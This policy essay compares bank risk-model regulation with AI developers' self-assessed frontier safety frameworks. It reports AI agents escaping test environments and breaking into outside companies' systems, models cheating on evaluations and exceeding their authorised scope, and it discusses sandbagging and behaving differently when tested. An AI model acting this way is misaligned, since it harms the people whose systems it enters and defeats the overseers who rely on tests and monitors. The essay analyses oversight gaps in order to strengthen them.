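In the **United Kingdom**, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. HM Treasury confirms that they take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the rules on internal models for market risk, which take effect a year later. In the meantime, banks may keep using the models they already have permission for, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026).

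The authority delayed the model rules partly to see what other countries would do, and in June 2026 it began consulting on changes to them. Traders Union's *PRA consults on Basel 3.1 market risk model changes in UK* reports that one proposal would extend the monitoring period for the attribution test from one year to three, so the authority can collect more data before the results affect a bank's capital.

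## How do AI developers assess the dangers of their own models?

The Basel Committee prescribes how banks must measure their trading risk, but no authority prescribes how AI developers must measure the danger of a model. Each leading developer writes a frontier safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their time. The developer then applies the framework to its own products.

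METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among other features, a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards for it are ready. Developers also say they intend to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

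### From a capability threshold to a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

A developer's staff apply a threshold by choosing tests, running the model on them and deciding whether the results mean the model has reached it. If it has, they add safeguards, such as tighter security against theft of the model or filters that block requests for help with weapons. Managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model. The developer can later change the framework, including the thresholds.

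Developers usually describe a threshold in words, but most tests produce a number, so the staff must also decide what score meets the threshold. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. The model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent.

| Attempts allowed per task | Expected share of tasks solved | Threshold reached? |
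|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | no |
| 3 | 49% | no |
| 4 | 59% | yes |
| 10 | 89% | yes |

A developer could defend any of these choices, because an amateur might give up after one attempt while a well-funded group could run the model thousands of times. A developer that wants to avoid underestimating a model should allow many attempts, but the developer in this example could stop at three and truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold.

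### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before employees begin using a model that was previously limited to research, and another before public release. OpenAI writes that the advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in these decisions, wording that does not commit them to examining each one.

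Besides its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California and the European Union, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes to the newer document, and the company reassesses it at least once a year. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is rewriting the older Preparedness Framework.

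Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the versions in force from late 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company.

Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports, in which its own staff estimate the danger from its models. The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report but had not requested one for the August report, according to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

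Anthropic also sets safety goals for itself in a public roadmap and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around the company's filters on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company compared the system with the participants, concluded that it had met the goal almost three months early and took the goal off the roadmap. Outside attackers are a demanding standard for comparison, but Anthropic chose that standard, built the system and graded the result itself.

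### The pledge to pause

Before the February rewrite, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics count this among the company's broken promises, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, goes through their list and the chief executive's replies.

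The argument for excusing a developer from its pledge to pause when competition is close is that a pause by one careful company does little good if less careful rivals continue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But the leading developers are usually close together, so the exception covers most of the situations in which the pledge would apply. It also excuses companies when they have the most to lose by pausing, which is when a promise to pause is most useful.

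Anthropic can still choose to slow down. In November 2026, it announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence of good intentions, but outsiders could not have demanded it, because Anthropic had not committed in advance to any condition that required it.

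### What METR found in Anthropic's Risk Reports

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but thought that Anthropic's evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

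METR agreed about the risk because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The miscounted answer was a small mistake, although it happened to favour Anthropic's conclusion. The weakness of the survey matters more, because such a survey could also lead Anthropic to conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of automated research had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

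Anthropic has set a threshold for this risk. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In the public version of the August report, it wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

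The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

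In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate based on benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

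A threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the scores cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The answer also depends on whether only the speed-up caused by AI counts. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, and counting only that part would reduce a doubling of the pace to a factor of 1.8, which is below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold and must adopt the stronger safeguards.

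Readers cannot settle the question from METR's assessment, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious reason, since METR was studying the danger of progress that is too fast, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same one.

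Anthropic deserves some credit. METR could contrast the public and private versions of the Risk Report only because the company had shown it both. In mid-November the company said it had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, but he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

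### Scores that depend on who does the scoring

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rated the work. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, or credit it with plans that a human researcher had suggested. The rise is large enough that Claude's share probably did increase, but the exact percentage deserves little trust until people have rated a sample of the same work without seeing the model's ratings.

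It is hard to guess whether Anthropic would want this number to be high or low. A high number impresses investors, and the company first sold shares to the public in November. But a high number is also a sign that the company is close to a threshold at which it owes the public stronger safeguards.

Even an evaluator with no product to sell can get very different results from the same tests. In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. One measure was the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test.

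Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four.

| Treatment of the four attempts with cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Leave them out | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time. Counting cheating as failure gives a shorter time horizon than counting it as success. A cheating attempt is a failure to someone who wants the work done, but it may be the most alarming result to someone worried about a model that breaks rules to reach a goal. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and it published the whole range. A developer that had to compare the result with a threshold of, say, 40 hours would have needed to choose one figure.

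### Cases in which OpenAI judged its own models dangerous

Developers sometimes rate their own models as dangerous even though they have an interest in a low score. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had earlier found only that Astra might reach this level, and it raised the rating after more tests.

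The decision required OpenAI to add safeguards and limit who could use the model's full abilities. But OpenAI made it weeks after its agents had broken into another company's systems, when a low rating would have been hard to defend. It began releasing Astra two days after the decision. Under its framework, OpenAI may sell a model at the Critical level if OpenAI itself judges the safeguards good enough.

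OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. This is the strongest example of restraint in 2026, because OpenAI's own tests led it to give up a product it was about to sell. It doesn't show how often developers have released models despite similar results, since outsiders usually hear about the tests only when a developer chooses to publish them.

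### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

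At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without permission, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The incidents happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, but later retreated from that claim, according to thezvi.

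The misconfiguration explains how the models got out, but not why they attacked systems they had no permission to enter. Developers have a reason to prefer the technical explanation, because they can repair a test environment in days, while a model that disregards limits may need retraining.

A failure in a safeguard can stay hidden longer than an attack because it may leave no victim to complain. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the filters meant to stop its models from helping with chemical or biological weapons. ai.rud.is points out that the company then revised an earlier assessment of that risk. During those months, Anthropic rated its safeguards on the assumption that the filter was working.

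OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. It ran the records of the July attack through the new system and found that its security team would have received an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because the engineers knew what the attack looked like when they built the system.

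An incident in September was a better test. A model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the live internet. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, so OpenAI noticed the escape while it was still happening. But the model still got out, two months after the company had promised to contain its agents better.

### Outside reviewers

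METR has become the most active outside reviewer. In 2026 it examined Anthropic's Risk Reports, investigated the Hugging Face attack and sent staff to look for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor agents. They found several in Anthropic's system in March. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's system and found more weaknesses.

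METR accepts no payment for this work, but it acknowledges in *Featured Research* that companies give it access to their models and computing credit to run them. It can review only what a developer agrees to show. This gives METR a reason to be gentle, since a developer might not invite it back after a harsh report. Its reviews of Anthropic show little sign of such leniency, but it cannot order a company to change anything.

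The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests frontier models before release. But it too depends on developers' cooperation, because no British law requires companies to submit their models or lets the institute block a release.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun working with some. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Evaluators who are present every day could notice a change to a test or threshold when it happens, rather than in a finished report. Their effectiveness will depend on whether they are allowed to publish their findings without the company's consent.

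On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risks. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, that cover the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Developers must assess and reduce the most serious risks, but they still do the first assessment themselves. Under these rules, OpenAI has committed to consider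 at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that make material changes to the framework must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

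California's approach makes a company's own promises legally binding, which gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory obligations. Critics quoted by thezvi say Anthropic's compliance document has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. If a court treats only the compliance document as the legally required framework, a developer could break the stricter promises in its other framework without a penalty.

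The US government has no general law of this kind, but it can still intervene. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Republican congressmen Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with support from Democrats. The bill would set national standards for risk assessment, incident reporting and independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Its sponsors took it from a broader AI bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

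In October Anthropic was circulating its own draft, under which the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The same month Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed federal standards and continuous testing, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

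Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier developers, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain because a Republican president can veto it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In early December, Lau, Frame and colleagues wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the states might act before Congress.

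## Which lessons from the banks hold for AI developers?

The closest published comparison between banks' risk models and AI developers' safety tests is in Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). He expects developers to manipulate safety metrics for the same reason that banks choose favourable assumptions when calculating their risk-weighted assets, which is that better numbers bring lighter requirements. *On the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Regulations* (2023) raises a similar concern about AI in finance, that if regulators test it on a fixed set of tasks, firms will optimise for those tasks. Before 2008, banks that later failed had reported capital levels that showed no sign of trouble.

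Mehta does not discuss the London Whale. The lessons below are inferences from JPMorgan's case and what AI developers now do, not established findings.

### A revised test and an unchanged threshold

JPMorgan kept its $95 million risk limit when a new model halved the risk estimate that the limit applied to. An AI developer can do the same by changing a test without changing the threshold for its results.

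Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if a model solves at least half of 100 hacking tasks. A new model solves 60. The staff then discover that someone has published solutions to 25 of the tasks. They remove those tasks because the model may have memorised the answers in training.

| | Old test (100 tasks) | Removed tasks (25) | New test (75 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model | 45 solved (45%) | 21 solved | 24 solved (32%) |
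| New model | 60 solved (60%) | 24 solved | 36 solved (48%) |

The new model is two tasks short of the threshold, so the developer can release it without stronger safeguards, even though it is as dangerous as it was before the revision. If a straight line through the two models' results is a reasonable approximation, a score of 50 percent on the old test corresponds to about 37 percent on the revised one, and the new model scored well above that.

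Whether the developer should lower the threshold to 37 percent depends on why the models did well on the 25 tasks. If the models had memorised the answers, their old scores were too high, and half of the remaining tasks may be the right threshold. If the tasks were easy, removing them made the test harder, and a model now has to be more dangerous to reach the threshold. The staff could find out by writing 25 new tasks of the same difficulty and keeping the solutions private. If the new model solves about 24 of them, memorisation doesn't explain its old score.

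The gap of two tasks could also easily be due to chance. A model that solves half of such tasks in the long run would solve 36 or fewer out of 75 about 41 percent of the time.

AI developers can run old and new tests side by side more easily than JPMorgan could, because they don't depend on records of past trading. A developer can run both tests on the same model within days, and on older models that people have already used for months. The comparison stops working when models score close to the maximum on the old test, as they did on Anthropic's tests of automated research. The developer then has to run the new test on weaker, older models to find which score matches the old threshold.

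Developers' frameworks have not made such a conversion easy. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with international standards for managing risk. The frameworks often didn't explain why a threshold was set where it was, or how test results related to the likelihood and severity of harm. Without a stated reason for the old threshold, nobody can say what an equivalent one would be. Anthropic, at least, has since rewritten its framework, so the finding may no longer hold for every company.

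METR counts 12 published frameworks with a policy on updates, but such a policy need not cover changes to the tests that the framework relies on. California's law may have the same gap, because a company that changed only a test could argue that its framework had not changed and that it had nothing to publish.

### Changes that lower the measured danger

JPMorgan's staff checked a risk estimate that had tripled and accepted one that had halved. An AI developer's staff face the same temptation to check only unwelcome results. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous skills, the company can release it sooner, so nobody on the release team has a reason to look for a mistake. Yet low scores often come from mistakes, for example because the model lacked a tool it needed, ran out of time or refused to attempt the tasks.

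Developers would benefit from a rule that people outside the release team review any test revision that moves a model below a threshold, or cuts its score by a fifth or more, before anyone relies on the result. This should be less work than the equivalent rule for banks. A bank's measured risk rises and falls constantly, while AI models' abilities mostly rise from one generation to the next, so a large fall is unusual.

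The rule would make the final results somewhat too high, because reviewers who look for errors only in low scores will correct scores upwards more often than downwards. That bias is reasonable when the alternative is to release a dangerous model by mistake, and developers already say that they don't want to underestimate their models. But the reviewers would have to compare scores measured under the same conditions. A model with a new filter may score lower because it refuses to help with hacking, which is a real improvement. Its score without the filter is a separate measure of its ability and should not fall.

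### Who builds, runs and scores the test

At JPMorgan, Patrick Hagan built the new VaR model and then ran it. Anthropic did something similar in October 2026 with its system for finding ways around its own filters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, gave one company 0 percent for third-party validation of its risk models because its framework didn't mention any.

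A company can separate some of the work cheaply and without outsiders. One team can write the tasks, another can run them, and a third can score the answers without knowing which model produced them. Running the test is the difficult part to separate, because the people who built a model usually know best how to get good results from it. A separate team may get a lower score through inexperience, which is the result the company would like. The builders should therefore help get the best results from the model, while someone else decides how many attempts it gets and what counts as success.

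Separation alone is also not enough. JPMorgan's Model Review Group was independent of the Chief Investment Office (CIO) and still approved Hagan's model. A reviewer needs enough time to test a model and enough authority to say no even when a product launch depends on approval.

### Several measures and an outside floor

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office had several risk measures, and its staff objected to each one. An AI developer that runs several tests can likewise object to each result, unless it decides in advance what it will do when most of the results agree.

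Mehta proposes three measures for AI models that companies use internally. One adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent experts and to those with deeper access. With his illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour through the ordinary public interface, so a developer would gain by letting outsiders in. Another measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack. The third, "effective compute-at-risk", is meant to show how much damage a misaligned model could do:

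*ECAR = C × A × R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model, *A* is its autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, and *R* is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect, also from 0 to 1.

Suppose *C* is 100 and *A* is 0.8. In a closed test environment, *R* might be 0.01, which gives a score of 0.8. If the model escapes and *R* rises to 0.5, the score is 40, or 50 times as high. OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment in July 2026, so a low *R* can be badly wrong just when it matters. To address this, Mehta would set a minimum *R* for very capable models. A minimum of 0.1 would give this model a score of 8, only a fifth of its score after an escape, so the score depends heavily on the minimum chosen.

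Another weakness of his formula is that it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the current leader, *A* for the older model falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score halves, although its abilities haven't changed. A regulator that kept the same limits would then repeat JPMorgan's mistake. It could avoid this by measuring autonomy against a named system that doesn't change.

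Mehta proposes that evaluators assign *A* and *R* from standard tables, so that developers can't choose convenient values. This would be an equivalent of the banks' output floor. Developers would publish both their own score and the standard one. Publishing both is probably the most useful part of his plan, because it works even if nobody agrees which score is right. If JPMorgan had published both teams' RWA figures for the CIO's portfolio, one nearly twice the other, investors would have asked about the gap.

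Developers could object, as banks did, that standard tests are crude. Banking lobbyists told the Basel Committee that internal models were more accurate than standardised approaches, according to Risk.net's *Banks reject Basel’s IRB data shortage claim*. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, accepts that incentives may bias a bank's model, but points out that regulators' own risk weights have failed too. It adds that any mistake in a global rule spreads worldwide.

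The objection is stronger for AI than for banks, since regulators have long records of loan defaults but nothing comparable for AI-assisted attacks. A common test could easily miss a dangerous skill. But a floor doesn't have to replace the developer's own tests. If a model needs stronger safeguards whenever it crosses the threshold on either test, a crude common test can cause unnecessary precautions, but it can't remove safeguards that the developer's test shows are needed. Regulators would also have to keep the common test's tasks secret and change them often, so that developers couldn't train a model to fail them.

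### Reports that someone has to answer

State laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents don't ensure that officials will do anything with the reports. The OCC received reports of the CIO's breaches but did not follow up on them.

Mehta considers the gap between finding a risk and acting on it one of the two main problems in AI governance. Under his plan, a government office would sort reports from developers and researchers, then pass each one to a group of specialists in a field such as hacking or biological weapons. Each group would agree in advance on what to do in an emergency, such as cutting a model off from the network. He acknowledges that the US agencies he has in mind have no power to demand these reports, so the plan would have to start as a voluntary pilot.

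A narrower duty would have caught the problems at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO). Reviewers would have to reply in writing to certain kinds of report within, say, ten working days, either accepting the explanation or asking for a better one. These could include reports of a crossed threshold, a large fall in a risk score or data that has stopped arriving. The list would have to be short, because an official who had to answer each of the CIO's more than 330 breaches would soon have been sending standard replies.

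### What banks can check and AI developers can't

A bank can compare its VaR with about 250 daily trading results a year. AI developers are trying to prevent events that are extremely rare or have never happened, so they have almost no outcomes to check their risk estimates against. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) observes that developers often have to rely on forecasts instead.

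Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models at 1 in 1,000, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90 percent, compared with 99 percent if the developer were right. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence for the developer's estimate.

Developers can backtest smaller claims. Before a release, a company could publish how often it expects its filters to fail or its agents to go beyond their instructions, then compare those rates with what happens in use. The eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's filters would have counted as a failed prediction. Such comparisons would show whether the company is usually too optimistic, but they wouldn't give the chance of a catastrophe.

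Banks also measure risk in money, so a manager could see at once that the CIO was $37 million over its limit. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that public estimates of AI risk mostly consist of capability scores, which are only an input to a risk estimate. A developer can't work out from a score of 60 percent on hacking tasks alone how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do, and can't add that score to one for biological weapons to get a total.

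Mehta adds that a developer has no trading partners who continuously price its risk themselves. This is a serious gap, because the banks that disputed the CIO's valuations were the most effective check on the CIO. AI abilities also change within weeks or months. A central bank can contain a panic by lending, but no institution could contain a dangerous AI system once it had spread. Mehta admits that bank-style ratios could give false assurance under these conditions, and he wants to test them in exercises before anyone relies on them.

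Supervisors approve banks' capital models in advance, but no authority does the same for AI developers' tests. JPMorgan's new VaR model didn't need the OCC's approval either, so in this respect the London Whale case is a better guide to AI than most banking regulation.

The largest difference between banks and AI developers is who bears the harm from a mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that nothing in model risk management is specific to finance, and that it applies wherever an institution delegates important decisions to a model and has to bear the model's errors. JPMorgan bore its own loss. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that most of the harm from AI risks falls on people who neither built nor bought the model, as it would if an AI model attacked a hospital's computers.

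Hendricks and Hirtle argue that banks want accurate models for their own use. This argument is weaker for an AI developer, which could lose far less from a catastrophe than everyone else. The argument still has some force, because a developer could lose its reputation, its staff and possibly its licence to operate.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it, whereas bond prices don't depend on whether a bank is running its VaR model. Mehta cites 2024 experiments in which frontier models could deliberately do worse on tests they recognised. Researchers call this sandbagging.

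Suppose a model goes beyond its instructions in 10 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer will measure a rate of 1 percent, and running ten times as many tests will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Sandbagging, in which a model fails on purpose, similarly lowers capability scores. A model that could solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but deliberately fails 20 of those 60 scores 40, below a threshold of 50.

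The 2024 experiments show that this can happen, but they don't give the rate for 2026 models, which a developer would need to correct its scores. More recent cases suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tests. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents had evidently recognised that there was a scorer, whether or not anyone had told them.

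People can adapt to the checks on them, and so can an AI model, even if everyone at the company developing it is honest. The nearest equivalent at JPMorgan was the behaviour of traders in the Chief Investment Office, who mostly chose favourable marks that would still pass the bank's checks.

Developers can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. If a model breaks its instructions in 1 percent of tests but 10 percent of real tasks, the tests are misleading. The comparison only works if the company's monitoring catches violations in real use, and in October METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring.

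### Licensed verifiers and insurers

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the government license independent organisations to judge whether a developer keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this model, and Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University.

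They argue that the public knows about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite right about OpenAI, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It is a strong point about Anthropic, which found its incidents months later by searching its records.

The FRONTIER Act would create such verifiers for companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to Fathom (2026), the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom also wants officials to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. The bill is still changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that a revised version would leave stricter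 state laws in force, but that the full text was not yet public.

Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that issued securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a good rating, which pressured the agencies to be lenient. He doubts that licensing would solve this, because a government able to judge the verifiers' work would already have much of the expertise it wanted from them. His point about payment is convincing, but his point about expertise goes too far. Officials need fewer experts to recheck a sample of verifiers' reports than to examine every developer, and they could assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose.

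Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated the risk would have to pay for the damage, so it would want accurate tests. Like JPMorgan's trading partners in 2012, insurers would be outsiders with their own estimates and money at stake.

Insurance works much less well for extreme losses. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion and covers a developer whose models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is $10 million. Its premium would reflect about 1 percent of the expected damage. Weil accepts this limit and wants public oversight of the worst risks. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That is plausible for hacking but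 less so for a biological weapon, because there may be no smaller claims to learn from.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests another parallel with bank capital, in which regulators would require developers to spend on safety research in proportion to the risks. The comparison is loose, because research may prevent an accident but, unlike capital, can't cover the losses from one.

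### Outside and internal audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a whole company, including its security and the models it uses only internally. It describes four levels of assurance, which differ largely in how much the auditor has to trust what the company says. The lowest level matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

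In early 2012 the OCC could ask JPMorgan for almost anything, but it was near the bottom of this scale because it relied on the CIO's own figures. Its access would have made a difference only if its examiners had asked for other evidence, such as the trading partners' valuations.

Two of the proposed rules fit the London Whale case well. First, auditors should be able to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers. JPMorgan's special review of the marks missed the bias because it applied the bank's usual test. Second, audit findings should lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues say that new releases and serious incidents, for example, should start a fresh review. A revised test that lowers a score should also start one.

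The proposal is least developed on how auditors are paid. It only calls for urgent work on ways to make them less dependent on the companies that pay them. It would, however, require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry, and it would create a body to inspect them. Some of its authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they know the subject well but might also gain from more auditing.

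A shortage of outside experts could be the harder problem. Freedman and Hadfield concede that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, but write that talent is not what is missing, and name METR and Apollo Research among the groups that have it. There may be enough outside experts for a few reviews a year, but continuous audits of every leading developer would require many more, because METR needed 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic.

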